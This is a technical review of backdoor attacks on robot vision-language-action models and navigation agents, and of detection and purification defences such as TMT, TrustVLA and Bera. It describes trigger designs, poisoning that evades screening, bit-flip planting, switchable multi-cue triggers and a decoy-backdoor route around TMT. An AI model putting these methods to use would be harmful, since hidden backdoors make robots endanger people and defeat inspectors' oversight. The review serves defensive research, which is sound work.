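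The transition part looks at the tokens $H_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and predicts their change on the way to the next layer:

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell+1} - H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell},$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ corrects for the fact that some layers change the tokens more than others. Its score is the average prediction error over the tokens with the largest errors, and it comes from one chosen pair of adjacent layers.

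TMT sets both thresholds from clean rollouts that it kept out of training. For the token part it takes the highest score in each rollout and computes

$$\tau_M = Q_{0.99}\left[\max_q s_M\right] + \mathrm{MAD}\left[\max_q s_M\right],$$

where $q$ runs over the queries and $Q_{0.99}$ is the 99th percentile. As in TrustVLA's threshold, the MAD adds a margin. The transition part converts its score into the probability that a clean rollout would reach one as high, and compares this with a fixed cutoff. TMT raises an alarm if either part crosses its threshold.

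TMT uses a backdoor incident to choose which layer transition to watch. The robot works at familiar tasks until the token part flags a rollout. The transition part then compares that rollout's errors at every layer with their clean values, and if they deviate enough overall, TMT treats the rollout as a confirmed backdoor incident. It then picks the transition whose error rose most relative to its normal variation. Suppose one transition's error rises from its normal 2.0 to 3.5, with a normal spread of 0.5, and another's rises from 1.5 to 2.3, with a spread of 0.1. The increases are 3 and 8 times the spread, so TMT watches the second transition from then on, although its error grew less. No person confirms the incident, so a false alarm that passed both checks could leave TMT watching an uninformative layer.

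### Results on unfamiliar tasks

The main test used OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, on LIBERO-10. TMT and ten rival detectors learned from clean rollouts of three tasks and were tested on the other seven. In a second version, they all learned from clean rollouts of all ten tasks. The table shows the trigger detection rate followed by the false alarm rate.

| Detector | Test tasks | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
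|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | Unseen | 100% / 0.57% | 83.43% / 8.57% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TMT | Seen | 100% / 1.6% | 95.4% / 0.6% | 100% / 1.25% |
| TrustVLA | Unseen | 100% / 0.57% | 18% / 50.86% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| TrustVLA | Seen | 100% / 0.2% | 18.6% / 22.2% | 10% / 21.88% |
| ReDiffuser | Unseen | 100% / 4% | 15.14% / 0.29% | 22.8% / 0% |
| ReDiffuser | Seen | 100% / 3.6% | 69% / 4.4% | 93.75% / 9.38% |
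| FIPER | Unseen | 0% / 1.71% | 5.14% / 1.14% | 26% / 0% |
| FIPER | Seen | 30.4% / 5% | 69.6% / 3.8% | 100% / 6.88% |

ReDiffuser and FIPER come from research on robot errors rather than backdoors. They caught most GoBA and DropVLA rollouts on familiar tasks, so a defender who knows in advance every task the robot will be given may not need a specialised detector. They missed most of these rollouts on unfamiliar tasks, which is where TMT mainly outperforms them.

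TrustVLA did badly against GoBA and DropVLA in both versions, so unfamiliar tasks can't be the main reason. On GoBA's unseen tasks, it flagged clean rollouts almost three times as often as triggered ones, so an alarm meant there was probably no trigger. Fu and colleagues built TrustVLA around the abnormal signals they saw in BadVLA and INFUSE models. A GoBA model has learned to treat the box as an object to pick up, so its response to the box may look much like its response to a can of soup.

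On unseen tasks, the mean detection delay was 0.28 queries for GoBA and 5.68 for DropVLA. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the gripper usually opened within about ten milliseconds, so many of the DropVLA alarms would have come after the object had fallen.

TMT's lead is smaller in what its paper calls preliminary tests of GoBA on two other models. On π0.5, TMT detected 87.67% of triggered rollouts with no false alarms, and FIPER detected 86.67% with a false-alarm rate of 8%. On VLA-Adapter, a smaller model, TMT detected 83.33% and ReDiffuser 79.67%, both with few false alarms.

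### How fair the comparison is

TMT used more information than the other detectors, which learned from clean rollouts alone. The layer for its transition part was chosen after an incident with the same backdoor on a familiar task. When the developers ran the two parts separately on GoBA's unseen tasks, the transition part caught 83.43% of triggered rollouts and the token part caught 0.57%. For DropVLA, the token part caught 15.2%. A defender whose robot first meets the trigger during an unfamiliar task would have only the token part, and would probably miss the trigger.

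TMT's developers also adapted all ten rivals themselves, mostly from methods for images, text or failure detection. Some results suggest that better adaptations were possible. DUP-MS, a detector designed for language models, had an AUC of 0.001 against BadVLA on unseen tasks and 0.000 on familiar ones. An AUC of zero means that every triggered rollout scored lower than every clean one, so an alarm for unusually low scores as well as high ones might have caught the attack. The TrustVLA adaptation looks sound at least for BadVLA, where its results are close to those of Fu and colleagues. Fu and colleagues did not test TrustVLA on GoBA or DropVLA, so the adaptation's results on those attacks have no independent figures to be checked against.

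The paper calls the comparison post hoc and a "reanalysis", so the developers specified it after they had seen results. Choices such as the cutoff for the transition part may therefore suit these particular rollouts. That alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 83.43% versus 18%, but it could explain smaller differences. The percentages are also consistent with 350 rollouts per condition for BadVLA and GoBA but only 250 for DropVLA, so the DropVLA test probably covered fewer than seven tasks.

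The GoBA tests don't establish whether the detector responds to the backdoor's effect or only to the toxic box, because the box appeared in all the triggered scenes and none of the clean ones. The detector's low false alarm rate on unseen tasks with different objects suggests that it doesn't simply react to anything new. A stronger check would be to place a harmless box in the scene, or to run a model without the backdoor on scenes with the toxic box, but the published tests do neither.

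### Removing the backdoor with paired scenes

The purification method in *TMT* uses paired scenes, with and without the trigger. A frozen copy of the backdoored model, $\pi$, chooses the actions for both from the clean scene, and a second copy, $\pi_\psi$, learns to reproduce them in either:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi_\psi(o, l) - \pi(o, l)\rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\psi(\tilde{o}, l) - \pi(o, l)\rVert^2\right].$$

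Here $o$ is the observation without the trigger, $\tilde{o}$ is the observation with it, and $l$ is the instruction. The left-hand term preserves normal skill, and the right-hand term trains the model to ignore the trigger. On LIBERO-10, task success with the trigger rose from 0% to 92.2% for BadVLA, from 0.4% to 94.8% for GoBA and from 0% to 95.5% for DropVLA. Task success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

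These are the best recovery figures for GoBA and DropVLA so far, but TMT's alarm identifies a query, not an object, so someone would first have to study the flagged rollout to find what triggered the attack. Pairing the scenes is easy in a simulator, which can copy a scene and add a box. On a real table, the defender would have to put every object back in place and repeat the same motions. The tests also used the same trigger as the repair, so they don't show whether a slightly different box or a second, undiscovered trigger would still activate the backdoor.

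Blocking the attacker's goal without restoring the user's can leave the robot in a dangerous state. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, let a GoBA-backdoored policy start on the attacker's task and then handed control to a retrained one. Three retraining methods stopped the robot from reaching the attacker's goal in every trial, but 22.5% to 40% of trials still included a drop or another physical incident, compared with 37.5% for the backdoored policy. Their method, SAFI, trains the robot to hold the arm still and keep its grip. Neither SAFI nor an existing method called RMU produced any incidents. SAFI needs poisoned demonstrations that have already been separated from the clean ones, and it doesn't complete the user's task, since the robot may be left standing with a toxic box in its grip.

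### Attackers who adapt

Neither the TMT experiments nor the AttackVLA defence trials include an attacker who designs a backdoor to evade the defence being tested. The closest example in this group is from GoBA, where a motion that ends in the usual basket got past a data filter with almost no drawback for the attacker.

How much an adaptive attacker could do depends on their access. Someone who only supplies demonstrations can't add a training term that keeps the model's internal signals normal, but they can still choose the motion and the trigger, which might be a household object that already appears in many clean recordings. A training service could shape those signals directly, as Fu and colleagues did in their small test of TrustVLA.

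Because TMT relies on an incident, such an attacker could also plant a second, harmless backdoor with an obvious trigger. They could let the detector find that backdoor and choose its layer to match, and hide the real one where a different layer reacts. Nobody has tried this, so it may not work. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), a paper on backdoors that words in the instruction can turn on and off, already uses the number of defences evaded as one measure of an attack.

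## Newer ways to plant and trigger a backdoor in a robot model

Most defences for robot models assume that a backdoor leaves evidence in a particular place. TrustVLA looks for a small region of the camera image, data screening looks for demonstrations that seem wrong, and testers hope to come across the trigger before the robot goes into use. Attacks from 2025 and 2026 put each assumption in doubt. However, nobody has tried to stop several of these attacks, so they may still turn out to be easy to stop.

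### A trigger in the arm's starting position

In *State Backdoor*, the trigger is a slight change in the joint positions from which a six-jointed arm begins its task. Many VLAs receive these positions as numbers alongside the image, so a defender has no object in the image to find and paint over. The attacker supplies poisoned demonstrations without knowing the victim's model. Someone must later put the arm in the trigger position, and the paper suggests a maintenance technician, who resets joints as part of the job. The attacker searches for a change small enough not to look odd to people nearby but large enough for the model to learn easily.

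The experiments used a low-cost physical arm, five models and five tasks, such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 90% in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and task, and 89.5% in the other. The table compares the average ASR with those of two attacks that use visible objects.

| Attack | Average ASR, physical arm | Average ASR, LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor | 93.6% | 82.2% |
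| BadVLA | 67.5% | 81.7% |
| TrojanRobot | 56.4% | 79.3% |

The starting position was hardly better than an object as a trigger in the simulator, where the lighting and the camera don't change. Its advantage appeared only on the physical arm.

Some of the figures are hard to interpret. On LIBERO-10, a small policy called ACT completed 48.3% of rollouts without the trigger, and the ASR was 45.7%. If the ASR counted every failure, ACT would have done better with the trigger than without it. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* also notes that OpenVLA does not take joint positions as a direct input, so it is unclear how the trigger reached it. OpenVLA may have recognised the pose from the camera's view of the arm. In that case the trigger does occupy part of the image, but painting over it would hide the arm, which the robot needs to see.

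*State Backdoor* tested three general defences, and all failed. Fine-pruning left the attack success rate (ASR) above 90% while the robot's normal skill declined. Compressing the images to 50% quality left the ASR at 86%. Semantic Shield, which directs a model's attention to meaningful parts of the image, lowered the average ASR from 90.0% to 89.7%. Compression and Semantic Shield work on images, so they could hardly have affected a trigger in the joint positions, and fine-pruning was the only demanding test.

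The paper tests no defence made for VLAs. TrustVLA repairs images, so it could not remove this trigger. TMT might detect an unusual pose, but its published tests used other attacks.

The paper also proposes using the same mechanism as a watermark. The owner of a dataset puts the arm in a secret position to check whether a model has trained on the data. Extensive fine-tuning gradually weakened this watermark, much as Zhou and colleagues found for BadVLA, and would presumably weaken a hostile backdoor too, so it seems a more promising defence. An operator could also make the arm move to a fixed position before every task to stop an attacker from using its position as a trigger, though a technician who can recalibrate the joint sensors might get around that.

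### Demonstrations that look successful

Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SilentDrift*, make the arm drift off course as it closes in on an object. Each action is a change in position, and the robot carries out a whole action chunk without a new image, so small errors add up. If $\delta_i$ is the error in step $i$, the deviation after $K$ steps is

$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \delta_i.$$

An error of 1 millimetre per step adds up to 5 centimetres over 50 steps, which is enough to miss a cup. The failure looks like an ordinary near miss to an onlooker.

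The poisoned demonstrations in this attack can look normal. The drift begins gradually, so a program that checks for sudden movements may miss it. Someone watching the recording sees a successful grasp, because the images come from a normal demonstration with only the trigger added.

Poisoning one recording per task, about 2% of the data, was enough to plant the backdoor. On LIBERO, a small model called VLA-Adapter had an average ASR of 93.2% and completed 95.3% of clean rollouts, compared with 96.6% for an unpoisoned version. For π0, the ASR was 92.7% and clean success fell from 93.2% to 92.4%. The ASR is relative, as in the TrustVLA tests, so VLA-Adapter still completed about 6.5% of triggered rollouts.

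Xu and colleagues did not test any defence, not even the motion checks that they designed the attack to evade. They support their claim of stealth with a mathematical argument and a visual comparison of example runs. The mathematical argument has a gap. It uses a curve that starts and ends smoothly, but the attack adds the curve's value to the size of each step, so the extra speed is greatest when the drift ends. If the recording continues after that point, the extra motion stops abruptly, and a check for sudden changes might detect it.

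The trigger is still a red dot in the image, which appears when the gripper is within 15 centimetres of the object. TrustVLA assumes that the trigger covers a small region of the image, which is true of this attack, so the defence might work. Replaying the recorded actions in a simulator could also help detect the attack. The attacker alters these actions but not the pictures of the arm, so the simulated arm should miss an object that it grasps in the pictures.

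Shorter action chunks might also help. The attack success rate rose substantially when Xu and colleagues increased the chunk from one action to four. With shorter chunks, a robot looks at the scene more often and has more chances to correct a drift, but it also needs more policy queries.

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* repeated the attack on another model, SmolVLA, and concludes from an ASR of 0% that the backdoor was never planted. But the paper's main success measure uses only the first action in each chunk, which a gradual drift would barely change. The paper also found a large difference between the robot's actions on triggered and clean inputs, so the backdoor may have had an effect that the success measure missed.

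The clean-action attack (2025) leaves the action labels unaltered. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, it uses tiny deviations or brief pauses that are harmless individually but together ruin a long task. If the labels match what the arm did, a replay would reveal no mismatch. Someone screening the data would have to decide whether a hesitant demonstration came from sabotage or a clumsy operator. Li and colleagues conclude that defences must detect changes that develop over time. Their description of the attack includes no defence test, so it is unclear whether existing detectors would miss it.

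### ATAAT is an attack

*ATAAT* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for planting backdoors, although its full title describes the framework as "against Backdoor Attacks". The paper reports a targeted attack success rate above 80% with 5% of the training data poisoned. The framework's method depends on the attacker's access. The work is intended to support future defences, so its results are not evidence that any particular defence works or fails.

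During training, learning the backdoor and learning the normal task pull the model's weights in conflicting directions, a problem Chen and colleagues call gradient interference. BadVLA avoids it by pursuing the two goals in separate stages. Chen and colleagues claim that their framework achieves a similar separation through poisoned data alone. If they are right, users who train a model themselves on downloaded demonstrations are less well protected than the BadVLA results suggested.

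### Changing the stored weights

*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) plants a backdoor by changing 68 of the bits (zeros and ones) that encode a model's weights. The attack happens after training, like InfrectroRL's attack on game agents, so screening the training data cannot reveal it.

Some of the changes make one internal signal respond strongly to a red mug, and the rest let that signal disturb the robot's actions. The attack needs both groups of changes to work. In a test on GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia, the robot completed its task in about 95% of triggered rollouts with either group alone and in 7.5% with both.

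The table shows the altered models' success rates on LIBERO with nothing added to the scene, with harmless extra objects, and with the red mug.

| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, nothing added | OpenVLA-OFT, other objects | OpenVLA-OFT, red mug | GR00T, nothing added | GR00T, other objects | GR00T, red mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.0% | 92.7% | 9.9% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 7.5% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 96.0% | 89.2% | 1.0% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 5.0% |
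| LIBERO-Object | 98.5% | 97.4% | 0% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 94.5% | 71.0% | 2.0% | 91.0% | 79.8% | 5.5% |

By BadVLA's formula, the attack success rate ranges from 90.22% to 100%. Clean success fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The low success rates with other objects on LIBERO-10 are mostly not due to the attack, since the unaltered models succeeded only 77.0% and 82.8% of the time in the same scenes.

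The attacker needs full access to the weights and internal signals, and must be able to change exactly the right bits. Zhao and colleagues mention Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in computer memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, but they report no hardware attack and no test on a physical robot. Flipping dozens of chosen bits with Rowhammer would probably be much harder than editing a file. When the researchers flipped 68 bits at random, the robot failed every task, so accidental memory errors are unlikely to produce a hidden backdoor.

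Zhao and colleagues tested no defences. An integrity check should detect the changed bits, and a user who received a clean model could remove the backdoor by restoring the original weights. But a check of the stored file would miss bits that change later in working memory, so the software would have to repeat the check on the loaded weights.

Testing with many objects might also alert an inspector to a backdoor, even if none of the objects is the exact trigger. The trigger for the altered OpenVLA-OFT was a red mug, but the model completed only 65% to 83% of rollouts with an orange mug in view.

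How well run-time detectors would work is harder to predict. The disturbance starts in the image tokens that enter the language model, and the token part of TMT examines those tokens. After the first layer, the disturbance affects the robot's actions almost entirely through the text tokens. TrustVLA bases its alarm on the image tokens, mostly in later layers, so it may have less to detect.

### Backdoors that can be switched off

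Inspection before use normally means trying suspicious inputs and watching for bad behaviour. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* describes backdoors that require several cues at once. One version requires a particular starting pose and an image pattern, another requires the pose and a code word at the end of the instruction, and a third requires all three. In the two versions with a code word, a different code word switches the backdoor off even if the other cues are present.

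Finding a combination of cues takes much longer than finding a single cue. If an inspector has 100 candidates each for the pose, the pattern and the word, testing them separately takes 300 trials, but testing every combination takes a million. An inspector who has found two of the cues may also wrongly conclude that they are harmless, because in the three-cue version no incomplete combination produced the attacker's action. An attacker who controls the instructions could also keep the backdoor off while someone tries to reproduce an accident.

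A robot that doesn't perform the attacker's action may still be behaving abnormally. In the version with a pose and a code word, the pose alone never produced the attacker's action, but the robot's action was close to normal in only 24% of cases. An inspector with only part of the trigger might therefore find a clue by comparing the robot's actions with its normal ones, without looking for a particular failure. The paper claims that someone who knew two of the cues in the three-cue version would always see normal behaviour. This is unproven, because the paper doesn't report how close that version's actions were to normal when some cues were missing.

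With SmolVLA, the two versions that can be switched off had an ASR of 63% to 71% on recordings from a physical arm. With OpenVLA on LIBERO, the ASR was 24.2% to 50.4%. These are shares of single predictions, not whole rollouts. They also depend on how close an action must be to the attacker's target to count as a success, and changing that limit moved one result from 44% to 83%.

The table shows how four detectors did with SmolVLA, with State Backdoor for comparison.

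| Detector | State Backdoor | Pose and word | Pose, image and word |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Isolation Forest, share flagged | 96–98% | 1–9% | 3–18% |
| Repetition test | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Action distribution shift | Detected | Detected | Detected |

Isolation Forest looks for unusual actions. Its setting should flag about 10% of clean inputs, so its detection rate against the new attacks was no better than chance. But the paper does not make clear whether the backdoor was active in this test. It interprets a similar result on OpenVLA as evidence that the backdoor looks normal when switched off, and in its distribution test the robot's actions changed greatly when the backdoor was on. Isolation Forest might therefore do better against an active backdoor than it did in this test.

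The two successful detectors would be of little use to an inspector, because both need inputs that contain the complete trigger. The repetition test presents a triggered input twice and raises an alarm if the second attempt produces the attacker's action more than 30% of the time. This would catch almost any reliable backdoor, but an inspector who could run the test would already have found the trigger. According to the paper's introduction, the attacks also evaded all three main defences on OpenVLA. The results support this only for the longest LIBERO suite, where the two versions with a code word worked in less than 30% of cases.

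The experiments did not include TrustVLA or TMT. The version with a pose and a code word has no image trigger, so TrustVLA cannot repair it. A filter on the instructions might be more useful. The code word was an unusual tag in brackets, and ordinary phrases with a similar meaning never activated the backdoor, so deleting unfamiliar tags would probably have stopped it. An attacker could get around such a filter by choosing an ordinary word, like DropVLA's "carefully".

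## Defences tried on physical robots

Resetting a scene by hand takes time, so researchers run far fewer trials on physical robots than in simulators. The main TrustVLA tests used 500 rollouts per condition, but the test on a physical arm used only 30. Bera and TMT also report results from physical arms, with equally small samples.

### Bera: rebuilding the image without the trigger

*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bera, a defence that removes suspicious parts of the camera image and fills in the gaps before the policy acts. The defender needs the model's token features and attention maps but does not retrain it.

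Bera first learns what normal image tokens look like. The defender takes a fifth of the episodes in which the robot completed its task, which probably contained no active trigger, and computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the token features in the last layer. In use, each token $b_j$ receives a score, its squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

$$s_j = (b_j - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (b_j - \mu).$$

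The score measures how far a token lies from the average, relative to how much clean tokens vary in that direction. Suppose tokens have two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. A token that is 2 above average on the first feature scores 1, while a token that is only 0.5 above average on the second scores 25. Bera flags tokens whose score exceeds a high quantile of the clean distribution.

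In the second test, Bera takes each layer from the middle of the network to the end, sorts the image tokens into six groups by the attention they receive, and selects the group that receives the most. (Bera uses six groups to match the number of joints in the arm, though it is not obvious why the two should be related.) It removes a token only if the token fails the distance test and is in the selected group in at least one of these layers. Requiring both should protect a can that the robot has to grasp, which attracts attention but should have normal features, and a new object in the background, which may have unusual features but shouldn't attract much attention.

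Finally, a masked autoencoder (a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image) rebuilds the image without the selected tokens, and the policy acts on the rebuilt image.

Li and colleagues tested Bera on a desktop robot with two six-jointed arms and a camera on its head. They used two robot models, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, on four tasks, with 30 trials for each combination. The trigger was a checkerboard covering 10% of the view, and the attacker aimed to make the robot move dangerously, such as by hitting a teddy bear or the table. The table gives the ASR for both models, and DexGraspVLA's recovery rate and clean success rate with Bera.

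| Task | OpenVLA ASR, no defence | OpenVLA ASR, Bera | DexGraspVLA ASR, no defence | DexGraspVLA ASR, Bera | Recovery | Clean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a drink can | 96.7% | 6.7% | 96.7% | 3.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Lift a cube | 93.3% | 3.3% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| Pull out a tissue | 93.3% | 3.3% | 93.3% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Shake hands | 90.0% | 6.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% | 76.7% | 90.0% |

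Across all eight combinations, the attack succeeded in 224 of 240 triggered trials without a defence and in 16 with Bera. Performance in trigger-free trials hardly changed, with 204 successes in 240 trials without Bera and 199 with it.

Average recovery on DexGraspVLA was 74.17% (89 of 120 trials), and the attack succeeded in 10 of 120. If both figures come from the same trials, the robot performed neither the attacker's action nor the user's task in the other 21. The paper describes an improvement in recovery from 6.67% to 83.33% on the drink can, but 6.67% is the recovery rate with UNICORN, a rival defence. The paper gives no recovery rate for the undefended robot.

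The results for SparseVLM, a method that saves computation by discarding image tokens, show the gap between blocking an attack and recovering from it much more clearly. In the handshake task with DexGraspVLA, SparseVLM reduced the ASR to 16.7%, but the robot shook hands in only 23.3% of triggered trials. Judged by ASR alone, SparseVLM would look like a fairly good defence, although it was not designed as one.

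Li and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed or replaced. They scored each version by averaging its clean success rate and the share of triggered trials in which the attack failed. The full method scored 87.5% and an undefended robot about 47%. Replacing the distance test with a random choice of tokens lowered the score to 57.5%, blanking out the tokens instead of rebuilding them lowered it to 68.3%, and removing the attention test lowered it to 78.8%.

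The attack poisoned an unusually large share of the training data. The paper states a rate of 30%, compared with 4% in the *AttackVLA* experiments. But it also describes each set of 100 demonstrations as 40 clean and 60 backdoored, with 20 for each of three triggers, which would make the rate 60% for a model trained on all three triggers and 33% for a model trained on one. Each demonstration pairs a single image, taken before the arm moves, with the joint movements that follow. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how well Bera works once the robot's hand starts to cover the trigger.

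A checkerboard trigger is also easy to detect. In a further test with OpenVLA and the drink can, Bera worked well against the checkerboard and a circular block, but a red bottle cap left a higher ASR. Li and colleagues attribute this to the cap fitting the scene. An attacker would prefer a trigger that fits in, so the main table probably overstates how much protection Bera gives.

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) proposes a similar defence that does not alter the objects needed for the task. It uses clean demonstrations to separate those objects from the rest of the workspace, then cleans any other regions that attract the policy's attention. This should avoid the failures in which TrustVLA painted over something close to an object the robot needed. But the defence would not check the needed objects themselves for stickers.

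### What 30 trials can prove

In the Bera results, an ASR of 3.3% means that the attack succeeded once in 30 trials. Another 30 trials might easily produce no successes or three. The Wilson interval gives a range of underlying rates that are compatible with an observed share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ trials:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

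where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For 1 success in 30, the centre of the interval is 8.6% and the margin is 8.0 percentage points, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%.

| Successes in 30 trials | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 11.4% |
| 1 | 3.3% | 0.6% to 16.7% |
| 4 | 13.3% | 5.3% to 29.7% |
| 15 | 50.0% | 33.2% to 66.8% |
| 30 | 100% | 88.6% to 100% |

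Thirty trials are enough to show that Bera weakens the attack, since chance can't plausibly explain a drop from 28 successes to one. They are too few to show that Bera works better on the cube than on the tissue, or that the remaining risk is small. Even if no attacks succeeded, it would take 73 trials to bring the upper end of the confidence interval below 5%.

Small samples also make it harder to compare Bera with rival defences. The strongest rival, DeDe, masks random parts of the image and rebuilds them. On the cube with OpenVLA, the attack succeeded in 14 of 30 trials with DeDe and in 1 with Bera, a clear difference. On the tissue with DexGraspVLA, it succeeded in 7 with DeDe and 4 with Bera, a difference that could be due to chance.

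The interval accounts only for chance variation. It is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions in which the robot will work, but a typical experiment uses one room and one trigger object.

### TrustVLA on an arm with two cameras

Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA on a six-jointed Piper X arm with one camera above the table and one on the wrist. The robot model, π0.5, had a BadVLA backdoor triggered by a purple wooden block. One task was to put all the imitation strawberries on the table into a bowl. The other was to put an orange block on a plate and stack a red block on top. The table gives the number of successes in 30 rollouts.

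| Model and condition | Strawberries | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 26 | 30 |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 17 | 28 |
| Backdoored model, trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Backdoored model with TrustVLA, trigger | 15 | 24 |

TrustVLA restored much of the robot's ability. The result on the block task is the more impressive of the two because the trigger resembled the objects the robot had to handle. The wrist camera also moved with the arm, so the defence worked to some extent against a trigger whose position in the image kept changing.

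How much damage remained depends on the baseline. Fu and colleagues compare the defended robot with the backdoored model when no trigger is present. For the strawberries, this gives

$$\frac{17 - 15}{17} = 11.8\%.$$

Compared with the clean model, the loss is much larger:

$$\frac{26 - 15}{26} = 42.3\%.$$

For the blocks, the two figures are 14.3% and 20%. The first calculation is the fairer test of TrustVLA, which can't restore skill that the model lost during poisoned training. The second is closer to what matters to the user, who wanted a robot that could pick up strawberries. Most of the difference between the two comes from the attack, which left the robot with nine fewer successes even without a trigger. BadVLA did little harm to normal performance in LIBERO, but on this arm, a user who knew how well a clean model should do would have had good reason to be suspicious.

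With only 30 rollouts, the 11.8% is very uncertain. The Wilson intervals are 39% to 73% for 17 successes and 33% to 67% for 15, so the data are too few to show whether the trigger still did any damage after the defence.

Fu and colleagues did not run the defended arm without the trigger, so their trial gives no evidence of how often TrustVLA would raise a false alarm on a physical robot or spoil a normal task. For the same reason, the percentages from the arm are not strictly comparable with the main LIBERO results, which use the defended robot as the baseline.

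### TMT and a simple rival on a WidowX arm

The physical test in *TMT* used GoBA, the backdoor that redirects the robot to another goal. The model was again π0.5, this time controlling a WidowX arm on four pick-and-place tasks. In one demonstration, the instruction was to put a carrot in a pot, but when an aubergine was on the table, the robot picked up a knife instead and moved it to the middle of the workspace. The detectors learned from clean rollouts of two tasks and then monitored the other two, with 30 rollouts per task.

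| Detector | Trigger detection rate | False alarm rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| RND | 100% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ReDiffuser | 100% | 16.7% | 1.000 |
| DUP-MS | 100% | 66.7% | 1.000 |
| FIPER | 100% | 26.7% | 0.958 |
| LogpZO | 66.7% | 0% | 1.000 |
| Deep SVDD | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0.917 |
| DeDe | 0% | 10.0% | 0.833 |
| TrustVLA | 0% | 8.3% | 0.528 |

RND (random network distillation) is much simpler than TMT. A small network learns, from normal data only, to reproduce the output of a second network with fixed random weights. It does this badly on unfamiliar inputs, so a large error suggests that something is unusual. In this experiment, RND received the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, but no camera images. It did as well as TMT even though it could not see the aubergine.

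The robot's movements probably revealed the attack, because carrying a knife to the middle of the table is unlike putting a vegetable in a pot. The paper does not report the detection delay for the arm, so RND may have raised its alarms only after the robot had started towards the knife.

RND did far worse in the simulator. Against GoBA on π0.5, it detected none of the triggered rollouts and falsely flagged 24.7% of the clean ones. LIBERO tasks probably differ more from one another than the four tasks on the arm did, which would make normal movements in a new task look suspicious. Five of the nine detectors had a perfect AUC on the arm, including DUP-MS and ReDiffuser, whose false alarms came from a badly placed threshold. The physical test was too easy to show whether TMT detects attacks better than simpler methods, so the argument for its extra complexity depends on the simulated results.

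The paper also doesn't state outright how many triggered rollouts TMT's 100% detection rate is based on. The false alarm rates fit 60 trigger-free rollouts, 30 for each of the two tasks. With no false alarms in 60, the underlying rate could still be as high as 6%. If there were also 60 triggered rollouts, TMT's underlying detection rate is very likely above 94%. But every detection rate in the comparison is a multiple of one sixth, which would fit a sample as small as six, and six detections out of six would be compatible with any underlying rate above 61%.

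TrustVLA detected no attacks here, as expected from its poor results against GoBA in the simulator. Fu and colleagues saw no false alarms in LIBERO, but the rate on the WidowX arm corresponds to 5 in 60. The comparison isn't exact, because TMT's developers used their own adaptation of TrustVLA on unfamiliar tasks, but it suggests that a defence with no false alarms in a simulator may still raise some on a physical robot.

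### Backdoors in wheeled robots

Reinforcement-learning agents, the kind that most Atari studies attack, have also carried backdoors onto physical robots. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes Daze, a backdoor that agents acquired in a simulator and that then caused harmful behaviour on two real robots, a TurtleBot2 and a Fetch. The paper describes this as the first such demonstration, to its authors' knowledge.

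Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, attacked a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Their attack, DGBA, uses a printed patch on the floor as its trigger. The patch changes what the camera records but not the lidar readings, so it appears alongside different distance measurements each time. A single fixed patch worked in only 43.4% of trials. DGBA uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce many versions of the patch during training, so the agent learns to respond to all of them.

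The table shows results on the physical robot for agents trained with two common algorithms, PPO and TRPO. BadRL is an earlier attack that poisons only the most influential training steps.

| Attack | PPO, clean success | PPO, ASR | TRPO, clean success | TRPO, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
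| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

Huang and colleagues do not report the number of trials, but their samples were probably larger than those used with the robot arms. A rate of 83.5% requires at least 79 trials, unless it is an average over groups of different sizes.

The comparison may disadvantage the older attacks. TrojDRL and SleeperNets work by changing rewards, which the paper's threat model does not allow. If Huang and colleagues applied that rule to all the attacks, the older attacks' low rates are not surprising. DGBA itself seems to need more access than the threat model allows. Under that threat model, the attacker only adds triggers to a small part of the training data, but DGBA also updates the policy with an extra training objective, which requires control of the training.

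The weak results for TrojDRL and SleeperNets show why a physical test of a defence has to start with a backdoor that works reliably on an undefended robot, as the Bera and TrustVLA trials did. If an attack works in only a fifth of trials on a real robot, a defence that does nothing will appear to stop it in the other four fifths.

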